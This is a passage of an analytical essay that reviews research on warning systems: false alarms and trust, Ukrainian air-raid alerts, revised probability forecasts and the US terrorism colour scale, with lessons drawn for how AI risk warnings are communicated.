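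Dixon, Wickens and McCarley later found, in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), that misses reduced only reliance, as expected, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. People who have heard many false alarms apparently decide that the device is poor and stop trusting its silence as well as its alarms. If that holds for public warnings, a forecaster who raises many false alarms becomes less able to reassure people as well as to warn them. The road-salting experiment cannot test this because its agreement score combines compliance and reliance.

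People also do not always follow a better alarm more closely. Wiczorek and Meyer had 80 students sort faulty products from sound ones with help from an automatic adviser. Some students had an adviser that was better at the task than they were, and others had one that was worse. Students with the good adviser relied on it too little, though they used it better when told after each decision whether they had been right. Students with the bad adviser relied on it when they would have done better alone, and the same feedback did not stop them.

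### False alarms at the wheel

Recent driving experiments do not show a simple link between reliability and response either. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, showed licensed drivers short dashcam videos, some with beeps to warn of a hazard. In their first experiment, every video contained a hazard, and the beep was sometimes missing but never false. Drivers located hazards faster with a beep, even a slightly late one. When the beep came half a second early, they were about 400 milliseconds faster.

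In the second experiment, half the videos contained no hazard, and false alarms made up 20% of the beeps for one group of drivers and 50% for another. The beeps no longer helped drivers detect hazards, and the group with the more reliable beeps did no better than the other. If drivers had responded in proportion to the beeps' reliability, the first group should have gained more.

A false alarm ratio of 20% is very low by the standards of tornado forecasting, so it is surprising that it was enough to make the beeps useless. But the drivers' task had also changed. In the first experiment, they knew that a hazard was coming, and the beep signalled when. In the second, they had to decide whether there was one at all, and they could do that very well by watching the road (they located about 93% of hazards correctly). Song and Wolfe acknowledge that a warning might help more if drivers were distracted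 or the hazard was hard to see.

They also list simulator studies whose results conflict with theirs. In several, warnings still made drivers brake sooner even when more than 20% were false. In others, compliance was about the same whatever the false alarm ratio. One found that false alarms had an advantage, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a real emergency. The effect of an unreliable alarm seems to depend heavily on what people can see for themselves, and drivers can see much more of the danger than people sheltering from missiles in a basement.

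### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

After Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine's government helped develop a phone app that tells people when an air-raid alert begins and ends in their region. In *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023) compared 3,256 of these alerts, from mid-March to the end of September 2022, with location data from about 17 million phones, around 60% of the country's mobile devices.

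They measured how far phones moved in each minute, from 10 minutes before an alert to 30 minutes after. Movement was steady beforehand and jumped when the alert came, so people were reacting to the alert and not to something they had noticed earlier. The reaction was strong in March and April, still strong in May and June, and much weaker from July to September.

Van Dijcke and colleagues checked whether people were moving less because they had found better ways to shelter. If people had switched to nearby basements, their phones should have kept losing altitude after alerts. Phones did so in the spring, but by late summer the change in altitude was about zero. If people had instead begun to shelter at home behind two walls, as the government advised, phones away from home should have shown no decline in movement. They showed almost the same decline as the rest.

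Van Dijcke and colleagues counted an alert as false if no attack followed in that place while it was in force. They then compared places where the recent share of false alerts was above the median with places where it was below. If people were learning to discount unreliable alerts, as the cry-wolf effect predicts, their response should have declined less where alerts were more accurate, but it declined just as much there.

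Van Dijcke and colleagues also compared places by how many hours each had recently spent under alert. In March and April, this made no difference to how people responded. Later, the response fell further where people had spent more time under alert. They conclude that alert fatigue was the main cause of the decline.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The response also fell a good deal in places with less time under alert, and the paper itself describes the decline in places with more as "marginally greater". Most of the drop therefore comes either from something other than fatigue or from fatigue shared by everyone in a country at war.

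The two comparisons may also separate the effect of false alarms from the effect of repetition less cleanly than they appear to. Imagine one town with 20 alerts, 16 of them false, and another with 60 alerts, 48 of them false. Both have a false alarm ratio of 80%, so the first comparison treats them as equal. But people in the second town have taken shelter unnecessarily 32 more times. If people keep a rough count of these occasions and ignore the ratio, as the tornado surveys suggest they might, a cry-wolf effect would show up in the second comparison and look like fatigue.

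Another explanation may be that people had learned how much danger an alert meant for them personally. An alert can cover a whole region, but even a real attack usually strikes only a few buildings in it. Someone who has come through dozens of accurate alerts unhurt can reasonably think the next one is unlikely to kill them, without being tired of alerts or distrusting them. Two other results fit this explanation. Within a single alert region, phones 275 kilometres farther from the front line moved about half as much. And on days when the government gave specific nationwide warnings about Russian plans, such as around Independence Day, the response to ordinary alerts was about 50% stronger. If people had simply been worn out, their response would not have recovered so readily.

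### How many casualties the alerts prevented

Van Dijcke and colleagues estimated that people's movements after alerts prevented 1,617 civilian casualties, compared with no response. The estimate falls to 1,269 if people would have taken some shelter anyway. If the response had stayed as strong as it was in the spring, 8% to 15% of the casualties that did occur could have been avoided.

They describe the first two numbers as a reduction in casualties of 35% to 45%, which overstates the effect. Those percentages are shares of the casualties that happened, about 3,600. To find the reduction, one has to divide by the number that would have happened without any response:

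1,617 ÷ (3,600 + 1,617) ≈ 31%

1,269 ÷ (3,600 + 1,269) ≈ 26%

A reduction of between a quarter and a third is still very large. Both that figure and the estimate of avoidable deaths rest on the link between movement and casualties in the early months, which Van Dijcke and colleagues adjusted for changes in weapons and in the intensity of attacks. But even if fatigue weakened the alert system somewhat, the system saved several times more people than died because of that fatigue.

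### Sirens since 2022

No later study of Ukraine has matched the phone data, and evidence from the following years is mostly anecdotal. Reuters' *After narrow escape, air raid sirens spark panic for a Kyiv child* (2026) reports that after more than four years of war, some people still hurry to shelters while others ignore the sirens. The child in the headline began to panic at alerts only after a blast hit her family's apartment.

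Israel has better data. The war with Iran in 2026 began with more than 13,000 siren alerts nationwide on its first day, according to Ynet's *Want to take a shower?*, and there were still thousands a day later that week. Myers-JDC-Brookdale's *Preferences and Protective Spaces among the Israeli public during Operation “Roaring Lion”* (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in late March. Despite the number of alerts, 82% said they always or usually went to a protected space. People with one in their apartment or on their floor went more often. Those who did not always go mainly gave reasons related to motivation and perceived risk, such as being tired or thinking a hit unlikely, rather than physical obstacles.

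The survey took place only once, so it cannot show whether compliance had fallen. It also relies on people's own accounts of what they do, and people overstate how well they respond to tornado warnings. An Israeli military official told The Media Line, in *Missile Barrage, Endless Sirens*, that there was no clear sign of a significant decline in compliance, though some people left shelters early or kept driving. The official has an interest in saying so, but the military had also narrowed the areas it warned, partly to keep people's trust, so it evidently considered losing that trust a real risk.

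A weaker response to later alerts is not always a bad sign. The Living Library summarises a study of evacuation messages that also used phone data. Phone connections in the warned areas fell by 80% within an hour and a half of the first alerts. Later messages had less effect, presumably because most of the people who were going to leave had already left.

### Applying this to AI warnings

The Ukrainian results concern people who lost sleep and working hours to alerts for months. Nothing in them suggests that members of the public would tire of four or five alarming news stories about AI a year. Fatigue is more plausible among people who follow AI closely and may read a warning every day, though these studies did not test warnings that take only a minute to read.

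A false alarm in Israel is closer to AI warnings in its rarity. On October 26, 2024, the country's earthquake warning system mistook a planned military explosion for a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and sent its first public alert, which reached more than a million people. Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner (2026), in *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*, surveyed 1,043 people soon afterwards, including some who had not received the alert. Most were still willing to follow such alerts and wanted to keep receiving them, but they were less tolerant of false earthquake alerts than of false missile alerts. One false alarm about an unfamiliar danger does not seem to ruin a warning system, but people may be less forgiving of it than of a false alarm about a threat they know well. An AI warning is more like the earthquake alert because the danger is unfamiliar.

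The findings about compliance are harder to apply to AI, because most AI warnings don't ask the public to do anything, such as going to a shelter, that researchers could watch people stop doing. Readers may still come to believe the next warning more or less. But the road-salting experiment gives a reason not to treat belief as a substitute for action, because students trusted the forecasts most in the group where the advice had no influence on them. A government could not learn from a poll showing continued belief in AI warnings whether people would put up with an inconvenient precaution.

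Reliance, on the other hand, applies to AI almost unchanged. Even people who can't act on a warning can relax when experts and companies are silent. If a serious incident then comes without warning, the machine-alarm research suggests that people will stop treating silence as reassurance. Companies that hold back warnings to protect their credibility run this risk.

The students also learned the next morning whether an alarm had been false, and Ukrainians heard an all-clear, usually within a few hours. Many AI warnings give no time frame and are never followed by an all-clear. Readers cannot learn how reliable warnings are from outcomes they never see, so their opinion of AI warnings probably depends more on what other people tell them about past warnings than on their own count of which ones were right.

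Stating a probability is the easiest remedy to carry over, since it takes little effort and doesn't depend on readers having an action to take. But it can backfire when the probability is low. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, when the chance of freezing was between about 17% and 23%, students who saw that number salted less often than students who saw only the temperature, although salting was worthwhile. Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are often in that range or below it. A reader who sees "10%" with no indication of what probability would justify a precaution may well decide that the risk is too low to worry about.

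## Experiments on forecasts revised up and down

In February 2015 the International Research Institute for Climate and Society lowered its estimate of the chance of El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that disrupts weather worldwide, to about 48%, from 63% the month before. A reader could take the 48% at face value or conclude that the chance would soon fall further. About two weeks later the institute announced that El Niño had arrived.

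Three claims about how people respond to revised forecasts are easy to confuse. The first, called the trend effect, is that people expect a forecast that has changed once to change again in the same direction, and experiments strongly support it. The second is that a risk raised to 30% worries people more than a risk lowered to 30%, but experiments have given conflicting results. The third is that bad news changes people's minds more than good news of the same size, and experiments offer little support for this as a general rule.

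### Why the latest forecast should be enough

Suppose an expert has weighed all her evidence and gives an event a 70% chance. If she expected to say 75% next year, she would already have a reason to say 75% today. So her present figure must equal the average of the figures she might give later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. A study due next year might move her to 80% or 60%, and if she thinks those outcomes equally likely, the average is still 70%. Her 70% already takes account of whatever made her give a different figure before, so a reader who trusts her gains nothing from knowing the old one.

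This rule is about averages, and it doesn't make a rise and a fall equally likely. As Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, points out, good forecasts often drift steadily in one direction, typically on questions about whether something will happen by a certain date. Say a volcano has a 10% chance of erupting within ten months, and the danger is the same every month. After one quiet month, the chance for the remaining nine is about 9%. The forecaster can be 99% sure in advance that her next figure will be lower. The average still comes to 10%, because an eruption would take the figure to 100%:

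0.99 × 9% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 10%

A reader who expects that forecast to keep falling will usually be right. But this kind of drift depends on the question, not on the direction of the last revision, so it doesn't justify expecting a rise after a rise and a fall after a fall on the same question. Expecting both would make sense if forecasters changed their minds too slowly, so that each revision was too small.

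### Expecting another revision

Hohle and Teigen (2015), in *Forecasting forecasts*, told 62 students at the University of Oslo about a fictional climate scientist who had published reports in 2000 and 2013. Half the students read that she had raised her estimate of the chance of about 3°C of warming by 2100 from 60% to 70%, and half that she had lowered it from 80% to 70%. The students then predicted what her estimate would be in ten years' time. Those who had seen a rise predicted 75.4% on average, and those who had seen a fall predicted 62.2%.

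The same students made predictions about sea level. Further experiments included 243 American adults recruited online and 101 Norwegian psychology students, who read about future grain harvests.

| Forecast for 2100 | Latest figure | Predicted next figure after a rise | Predicted next figure after a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-level rise | 40 cm | 50.1 cm | 36.9 cm |
| Chance of 3°C warming (Norwegian students) | 70% | 75.4% | 62.2% |
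| Chance of 3°C warming, from a scientist (US adults) | 70% | 76.7% | 63.8% |
| Chance of 3°C warming, from a computer (US adults) | 70% | 69.2% | 59.5% |
| Grain yield per 1,000 square metres | 500 kg | 511.8 kg | 425.8 kg |
| Chance of a 500 kg yield | 60% | 65.3% | 48.3% |

In every group, most people predicted a further change in the same direction. Only 10% to 16% of participants in each experiment gave the latest figure, which is the prediction that follows from the argument about averages.

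Hohle and Teigen included the computer model to test whether people were sensibly allowing for a human forecaster's slowness to revise. A climate model has no pride or habits to slow its revisions, yet 68% of the people who read about one expected the trend to continue, compared with 73% of those who read about a scientist, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the model's forecast had risen, the average prediction was slightly below 70%, but this was because a minority gave very low answers, perhaps thinking that warming of "about 3°C (5.4°F)" was too exact to be likely.

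One possible cause is that people confuse a change in a forecast with a change in the world. If the sea had risen from 20 to 40 cm because ice was melting, people could reasonably expect it to keep rising. But a scientist who raises her estimate from 20 to 40 cm may only have improved her model.

The questionnaires probably exaggerated the effect. Participants tend to assume that researchers mention a fact because it matters, and these participants knew almost nothing about the scientist except her two figures. But they could also have used the old figure by averaging it with the new one, and far fewer did.

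In *When probabilities change*, Hohle and Teigen (2019) looked for conditions that would remove the effect. It persisted when participants considered reasons for the revision, and also when the two forecasts came from different experts. It disappeared when participants also saw an earlier forecast that broke the trend, as in 70%, then 60%, then 70% again. A longer record can therefore prevent the effect, at least if the forecasts go both up and down. Explaining a revision may still help, because thinking about why a figure might have changed is different from hearing the forecaster's actual reason, particularly if she adds that she expects no further change.

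### Worry after a rise and after a fall

The experiments that measured worry gave less consistent results than those that collected predictions, although someone who expects a risk to keep rising might reasonably worry about it more.

Hohle and Teigen reanalysed an earlier experiment by Juanchich, Teigen and Villejoubert in which participants read that a profiler had revised the probability of a suspect's guilt to either 40% or 60%. Participants were more convinced of the suspect's guilt when the probability had risen to a given level than when it had fallen to the same level. The direction of the revision explained 11% of the variation in their answers, while the final probability explained 7%.

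The most cited evidence on revised risk levels is the landslide study in the 2015 paper. Seventy-eight students read about three mountains, all now at the yellow (moderate) level. Two weeks earlier, one had been green, one yellow and one red. The students ranked the three groups of people living below the mountains by how worried each group would be. In a direct comparison, 67.6% thought residents would worry more if the level had risen from green to yellow than if it had fallen from red to yellow.

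That result is weaker evidence about worry than it seems. The students were guessing how other people would feel, and the ranking did not allow ties, though four students commented that there should be no difference. When asked to imagine that a landslide had happened and say where it would surprise them more, they split almost evenly, with 48.6% choosing the mountain whose forecast had been revised up and 51.4% the one whose forecast had been revised down. If they had thought the mountain with the raised forecast was more dangerous, a landslide there should have surprised them less.

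In the earthquake study, 210 American adults said how concerned they would be if they lived in a given city. In one city the risk had risen from 20% to 35% on a 100-point scale, in another it had stayed at 40%, and in the third it had fallen from 60% to 45%. Some participants saw all three cities and others saw only one.

| City's risk | Worry, one city seen (1 to 7) | Worry, all cities seen (1 to 7) | Predicted next risk, all cities seen |
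|---|---|---|---|
| Rose from 20% to 35% | 4.43 | 4.00 | 40.2% |
| Stayed at 40% | 4.25 | 4.48 | 40.0% |
| Fell from 60% to 45% | 4.35 | 4.69 | 38.3% |

Among people who saw only one city, worry did not differ significantly between the three cities. The direction of the change may still have had an effect, because the city with a rising risk had the lowest current risk but caused about as much worry as the others. Alternatively, people may not have known whether 35% on an unfamiliar scale was high.

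People who saw all three cities worried least about the one where the risk had risen, even though they predicted that its risk would soon be slightly higher than that of the city where the risk had fallen. They extrapolated both trends but based their worry on the current figures. This is the clearest sign that the trend effect can occur without greater worry.

A later conference poster by Løhre, Teigen and Hohle, *Trusting an uncertain forecaster*, cites the 2015 paper for the claim that an upgraded risk causes more worry than a downgraded one at the same level. But the 2015 paper reports little effect of trend on worry and no clear effect on surprise.

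Maglio and Polman (2016) provide the best evidence that the direction of a revision affects how a risk feels. Collins, in *How Changing Predictions Affect Our Decision-Making*, describes one of their experiments, in which 76 people on a university campus read about the chance that climate change would wipe out barn swallows by 2050. The latest estimate was 30% for everyone, but the initial estimate was 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. On a seven-point scale, extinction felt 36% closer to people who had seen the estimate rise than to people who had seen it fall, and 11% closer than to people who had seen no change.

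Going by these percentages, the fall had more effect than the rise. If the group that saw a fall had an average score of 100, the group that saw a rise had 136, and the group that saw no change had 136 ÷ 1.11, or about 123. The rise therefore added about 13 points and the fall took away about 23. With about 25 people in each group, that difference may be due to chance. But the experiment gives no reason to think that raising a risk affects people more than lowering it, and much of the gap between the group that saw a rise and the group that saw a fall may be relief.

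Maglio and Polman ran ten studies on subjects from weather to alien life, some of which measured choices as well as feelings. The University of Toronto's *What's the likelihood of THAT happening?* describes one in which shoppers at a farmers' market chose between two free bottles of wine, a cheap one with no risk of contamination and an expensive one with a 15% risk. They were more willing to take the expensive bottle if its risk had fallen from 20% than if it had risen from 10%. Revised odds of an ice hockey championship also changed how much liquor bartenders in Chicago sports bars expected to sell.

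Maglio and Polman attribute the effect to psychological momentum, in which an event feels closer because people expect its probability to keep rising. One of their results supports this explanation. *What are the Odds?*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna (Vrablicz, 2021), reports that the difference between rises and falls disappeared when participants believed there would be no further revision.

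Vrablicz's own experiment did not find the effect. The 106 participants read about plans, such as a camping trip that needed sunny weather, where the chance of a good outcome had either risen from 90% to 95% or fallen from 100% to 95%. On a seven-point scale of distance, the plans scored 3.18 after a rise and 3.19 after a fall. Given the spread of the answers, a true difference of more than about 0.4 points is unlikely. A gap as large as the one for barn swallows would be about a full point if scores were near the middle of the scale.

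This was not a direct replication, however. A probability of 95% has almost no room to rise, so people who had seen it go up had little reason to expect another increase. Participants were also asked about the camping trip, while the revised probability was for the weather. Vrablicz notes that Maglio and Polman's experiments on felt closeness all used final probabilities below 50%. The null result may show only that the effect is weak near certainty. Most published estimates of AI catastrophe are well below 50%, where there is more evidence for the effect.

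Experienced people may respond in the opposite way. Hovem, Mannberg and Terum (2018), in *Do trends in forecasted avalanche danger affect our perception of the current avalanche hazard*, tested 63 people whose work exposes them to avalanches. Each considered one forecast that had risen from level 2 to level 3 and another that had fallen from level 4 to level 3. On average, they thought the danger was higher when the level had just fallen from 4. The amount of information they received about the avalanches made no difference.

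This result conflicts with the landslide study, although both used named levels. The avalanche workers judged the danger itself, whereas the students guessed how worried other people would be. The workers' experience probably matters too, since a slope that was at level 4 yesterday may still have the weak layer of snow that put it there. Hohle and Teigen had remarked that a mountain recently at red has, if anything, the more worrying record. For hazards that linger, it seems sensible to treat a recent high level as a reason for caution, and treating a lowered level as an all-clear may be a mistake.

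A rise probably makes an unfamiliar and fairly unlikely event feel closer than a fall to the same figure does. There is much less evidence that a rise makes people more worried, and none of these experiments followed people through a series of real revisions. Outside the laboratory, unequal news coverage of rises and falls could also cause different reactions, regardless of how people read the numbers.

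### Good news and bad news

Testing the claim that people move further on bad news than on good requires comparing the sizes of the two changes. The predictions in the 2015 paper allow this comparison, but it settles little. In four of the six rows of the first table, people went further beyond the latest figure after a fall than after a rise. For the chance of a 500 kg harvest, for example, they went down another 11.7 points after a fall and up only 5.3 after a rise. But a fall is bad news for harvests, while a rise is bad news for temperature or sea level, and people also went further in the direction of bad news in four of the six rows.

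In the earthquake study, falls in risk affected people's predictions more than rises did. Among people who saw a single city, those who had seen the risk fall predicted a further drop of 8.9 points, and those who had seen it rise predicted a further increase of 5.2 points.

Some of the extra movement downwards may come from the percentage scale. If the starting point is 70%, a careless answer can be up to 70 points too low but only 30 points too high, so careless answers pull the average down. Hohle and Teigen attribute some of the rest to what people already believed. More people expected a trend to continue when it was upward for sea level and temperature or downward for grain, and those who believed most strongly in human-caused climate change tended to predict worse outcomes.

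*Acceleration Neglect in Trend Extrapolations* reports that people predict only a small acceleration after an unexpected event that pushes in the same direction as a trend, but a larger slowdown after one that pushes against it. The asymmetry depends on whether the event fits the trend, not on whether the news is good. If this applies to risk estimates, news that contradicts a long series of increases would change expectations more than news that fits it.

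Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, found that people changed their estimates of personal risks more after good news than after bad news. They asked people to estimate their own chances of misfortunes such as illness or robbery, showed them the average for people like them, and asked again. A person who guesses a 40% chance of some illness and learns that the average is 30% has received good news, while a person who guesses 20% has received bad news. *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* sorts answers in the same way.

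Critics doubt that this shows optimism. In *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (2016), Shah, Harris and colleagues showed that simulated people with no bias could produce the same pattern because of how the task sorts and scores answers. They also tested pleasant events, where optimism should make people respond more to an unexpectedly high chance, and did not find that bias. Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 with further tests in which the effect remained. The dispute is about whether people favour good news or treat good and bad news alike. Neither side's results suggest that bad news generally influences beliefs about personal risks more than good news does.

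When the risk is shared, whether people respond more to good or bad news seems to depend on what they already believe. Sunstein, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues (2017), in *How People Update Beliefs about Climate Change*, asked Americans how much warming they expected and then told them that scientists had revised their estimates up or down. People who strongly believed in human-caused climate change responded more to the news that warming would be worse, while people who doubted it responded more to the news that warming would be milder. An average over all participants would hide this difference, and could show a stronger response to either kind of news depending on who took part.

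In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) gave people the same information for two tasks. People responded too little to new evidence when judging the underlying state of affairs, and too much when revising a forecast of future outcomes. That might also help explain why the earthquake participants extrapolated so readily but did not worry accordingly. Predicting the next figure is a forecasting task, while deciding how worried to be is closer to judging how dangerous the city is now.

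### Trust in forecasters who change their minds

Forecasters worry that a revision will make them look unreliable. Most of Hohle and Teigen's participants took two different figures as a sign of which way the expert's estimate was moving, so they apparently did not see a contradiction. In the 2019 paper, Hohle and Teigen found that two forecasters who disagreed seemed closer to agreement when both revised in the same direction than when they revised in opposite directions.

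In the same paper, when the event happened, people judged a forecast that had been lowered from 50% to 40% to be less accurate than a single forecast of 40%. A forecaster who fears this judgement has a motive to leave a risk estimate high after the evidence for it has weakened. This motive resembles the fear of blame that keeps people from giving warnings, but it encourages forecasters to keep an old warning in force.

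Experts may also revise how uncertain they are. Løhre and colleagues showed people a climate scientist's predictions as ranges, such as 1.4°C to 3.1°C of warming. In their first experiment, people trusted a scientist whose range had narrowed more than one whose range had widened. In the second, narrowing did not increase trust. Widening the range upwards seemed to do less damage than widening it downwards, though the difference was not quite statistically significant for trust (p = 0.061). Perhaps people see a higher top figure as a warning and a lower bottom figure as a sign of doubt. An expert who admits to greater uncertainty may therefore lose some trust, but the evidence is weak.

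The broader idea that trust is easier to lose than to gain comes largely from Slovic's *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993). He had students rate how 45 imagined news items about a nuclear power plant would affect their trust in its managers. The bad items had much more effect than the good ones. However, the items were not matched for size. A cover-up is dramatic, while careful record-keeping is what people expect, so the study may have compared large events with small ones.

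Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and again found that bad events affected trust more than good ones. But people with clear opinions mostly interpreted events to fit those opinions, so supporters and opponents responded differently. Bad news had a greater effect than good news among people with intermediate views. This result is narrower than the usual saying about trust. It also concerns accidents and misconduct, not correctly explained changes of estimate, so it doesn't show that revising a forecast destroys trust.

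None of these experiments used a forecast about AI. The climate studies are probably the closest comparison, because AI forecasts also look years ahead, most readers cannot check them, and many people already have firm opinions about AI. If the comparison holds, people who already fear AI would respond most to a raised risk estimate, and sceptics to a lowered one. To test this directly, researchers could show separate groups the same AI risk level after a rise, after a fall or with no earlier level given, then ask how worried they were, what they expected the next level to be, and which precautions they would accept.

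## Two public alert scales: US terrorism colours and WHO pandemic phases

Two public scales from the 2000s show how official risk levels rose and fell in practice, and there are good records of what officials announced and when. The United States used five colours to rate the terrorism threat from 2002 to 2011. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, used six numbered phases during the 2009 influenza pandemic. Both scales drew heavy criticism, and officials later replaced them.

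### The colour scale and its record

President George W. Bush introduced the colours in March 2002, six months after al-Qaeda's September 11 attacks. From lowest to highest, they were green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). According to the Columbus, Georgia Office of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System*, officials intended each colour to reflect both how likely an attack was and how serious it might be. People could not tell from a change of colour whether the likelihood or the seriousness had changed.

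The scale started at yellow. The Department of Homeland Security kept a chronology of later changes with its reasons, which this table condenses:

| Raised | Lowered | Days | Where | Reason for raising | Reason for lowering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 10, 2002 | Sept 24, 2002 | 14 | Whole country | Captured operative described planned attacks | Anniversary over, plots disrupted |
| Feb 7, 2003 | Feb 27, 2003 | 20 | Whole country | Reported plans against hotels and apartment buildings | Intelligence review, end of the Hajj |
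| Mar 17, 2003 | Apr 16, 2003 | 30 | Whole country | Expected retaliation for the Iraq war | Intelligence review |
| May 20, 2003 | May 30, 2003 | 10 | Whole country | Bombings in Saudi Arabia and Morocco | Fewer signs of attack, holiday over |
| Dec 21, 2003 | Jan 9, 2004 | 19 | Whole country | Many more threat reports | Threat diminished, holidays over |
| Aug 1, 2004 | Nov 10, 2004 | 101 | Financial firms in three areas | Specific information about targets | Better security |
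| July 7, 2005 | Aug 12, 2005 | 36 | Mass transit | Bombings in London | Better security |
| Aug 10, 2006 | Still orange in Nov 2010 | Over 1,500 | Flights | Alert in Britain, fear of copycats | |

The US terrorism alert reached red once, for three days in August 2006, and only for flights from Britain. The Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010) still listed the airline sector at orange more than four years later.

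The whole country went to orange five times and came back to yellow within a month each time, contrary to the common claim that the scale only went up. But flights stayed at orange for years, and the country never went below yellow. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* remarked that the system had never reached green or blue, so yellow was in effect the default.

The chronology does not explain this. A task force that reviewed the scale in 2009 came closest to doing so, in a text reproduced as Security Debrief's *Six Major Themes*. Its members thought that the country would always have to stay on guard after September 11, and that the Department found it "institutionally difficult" to lower a level. Fear of blame is a likely reason, since an official who lowered the level to blue a week before an attack would be blamed for years, and leaving it at yellow carried no obvious risk. But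 a level that never changes gives people no new information, and the task force proposed making "guarded" the normal state and cutting the five levels to three.

The reasons in the table also differ in kind. In 2004 and 2005 the Department lowered the level because security had improved, without suggesting that terrorists had lost interest. When it raised the level for trains and buses in July 2005, it said it had no specific, credible information about an imminent attack in the United States. That was a precautionary rating, which officials assign because they cannot rule out a danger, not because they have evidence of it. An orange level could therefore mean either that officials knew of a plot or that they had a reasonable worry about one.

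No attack of the kind feared occurred during the five national alerts. By a simple count they were false alarms, but the White House attributed the first reduction in the alert level partly to disrupted plots, a claim the public could not check.

### What the colours asked people to do

Each level triggered specific actions by federal agencies and state and local governments, but advice to everyone else hardly depended on the colour. In August 2009, when the alert level was yellow nationally and orange for flights, the Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2009) told people to keep an emergency kit, make a family plan, stay informed and report anything suspicious. It referred air passengers to a list of permitted items. The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Advisory System* listed vagueness and the lack of specific protective measures among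 the scale's problems, and *Transparency Policy* also described the warnings as too vague to make officials, businesses or citizens act.

This probably explains why the task force reached different verdicts for institutions and the public. It found that the scale worked reasonably well for institutions, many of which had written plans for each level. It found the public indifferent at best, with "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst. That was the panel's judgement, not a survey result, and its members split evenly on whether to keep the colours.

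The government asked ordinary people to do little more under an orange alert than under a yellow one, so nobody could measure compliance with orange alerts. Researchers studied news coverage and opinion polls instead.

### How television covered rises and falls

*Post-9/11 Terrorism Threats, News Coverage, and Public Perceptions in the United States* (Nacos, Bloch-Elkon and Shapiro, 2007) examined summaries of 373 items about terrorist threats that aired on the ABC, CBS and NBC evening news from October 2001 to the end of 2004.

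| | Level raised | Level lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on the national level | 18 | 15 |
| Average length of those reports | 5 min 20 s | 1 min 34 s |
| Reports on regional or city levels | 5 | 2 |
| Average length of those reports | 2 min 56 s | 20 s |
| Share of reports that led the programme | 100% | 13% |

The networks reported reductions almost as often as rises, but much more briefly and later in the programme. They spent about 96 minutes on rises in the national level and 24 minutes on reductions, estimated by multiplying the number of reports by their average length. In May 2003, CBS spent 642 words on the move to orange and 43 on the return to yellow ten days later. NBC led with the rise and did not mention the reduction.

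Nacos and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks' preference for dramatic news. Reporters also had less to say about reductions. When the Department lowered the level in April 2003, it cited only a review of intelligence, and there were no new suspects or targets to discuss. Casual viewers were much more likely to learn that an alert had begun than that it had ended.

### Public concern and presidential approval

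The share of Americans who thought a terrorist attack "very likely" within a few months rose from 14% in January 2003 to 29% in February, the month of the second national alert. The share who were very worried about an attack in the near future rose from 18% to 34%. Over the whole period, Nacos and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between the number of official warnings in a month and the share who thought an attack very likely (1 would be a perfect match).

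These changes are large, but they don't measure the effect of the colours alone. The count of warnings includes both rises in the level and spoken warnings that didn't change it. In June 2002, the share who thought an attack very likely rose from 29% to 36% while the scale stayed at yellow, just after the attorney general announced the arrest of a man accused of planning a radioactive "dirty bomb". February 2003 was also the last month before the invasion of Iraq. Both warnings and worry declined over the period, so they would correlate to some extent even if neither affected the other.

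There is even less evidence about the effect of lowering the alert level. Nacos and colleagues call the effect on the public one-sided, but they base this on the scant coverage of reductions, not on a measured change in worry afterwards. Their data show that television treated rises and falls very differently, but not whether a return to yellow reassured anyone.

The same difficulty affects their finding about the president. Bush's approval was generally higher in months with more official warnings (a correlation of 0.68), and Nacos and colleagues conclude that warnings tended to support his ratings. His overall approval rose from 59% to 70% between February and April 2003, but Americans usually rally to a president at the start of a war. The first move to orange, in September 2002, fits their conclusion badly, because approval of his handling of terrorism fell from 83% in July to 74% in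 September and October.

*Terrorism Warnings as Strategic Appeals* reports the opposite relationship. Over the two and a half years after September 11, warnings coincided with lower presidential approval, and news coverage of the administration tended to become more favourable after each one. This suggests that officials timed warnings to help the president when his approval was low. Both studies could be right if approval fell before a warning and recovered after it, but monthly averages are too coarse to show that. Even if officials timed warnings for political gain, neither study shows that they issued any they did not believe.

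### The replacement: alerts with an end date

In 2011 the Department replaced the colours with the National Terrorism Advisory System, which has no permanent level. The Department issues an alert when it has credible information about a threat, and reserves the most urgent kind for threats that are also specific and about to happen.

Sacramento Ready's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)* describes two rules that address the old scale's faults. Every alert has an expiry date, though the Secretary of Homeland Security can amend, extend or cancel it before then. The Department must distribute every change, including a cancellation, in the same way as the original alert. The second rule corrects the government's share of the imbalance in publicity between rises and falls in the alert level, but broadcasters can still give a cancellation only 20 seconds of airtime.

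An alert with an expiry date ends unless somebody decides to continue it, so officials don't need the courage to lower it. The 2009 task force wanted levels to drop automatically within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping them up. Under that rule, three of the five national alerts would have needed a fresh decision. If each extension had also lasted 15 days, officials would have had to renew the orange level for flights about 100 times by November 2010, with credible intelligence each time. An expiry date also lets people score a warning that would otherwise stay open.

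The new system may have issued too few alerts. Grossman (2015), in a Stanford thesis, found that it had issued none in its first four years. Those years included the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013, which counts as a miss. Perhaps no known threat had met the standard for an alert, or perhaps the standard was too high. The public could not tell which, so it had little reason to find the lack of alerts reassuring.

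### The pandemic phases

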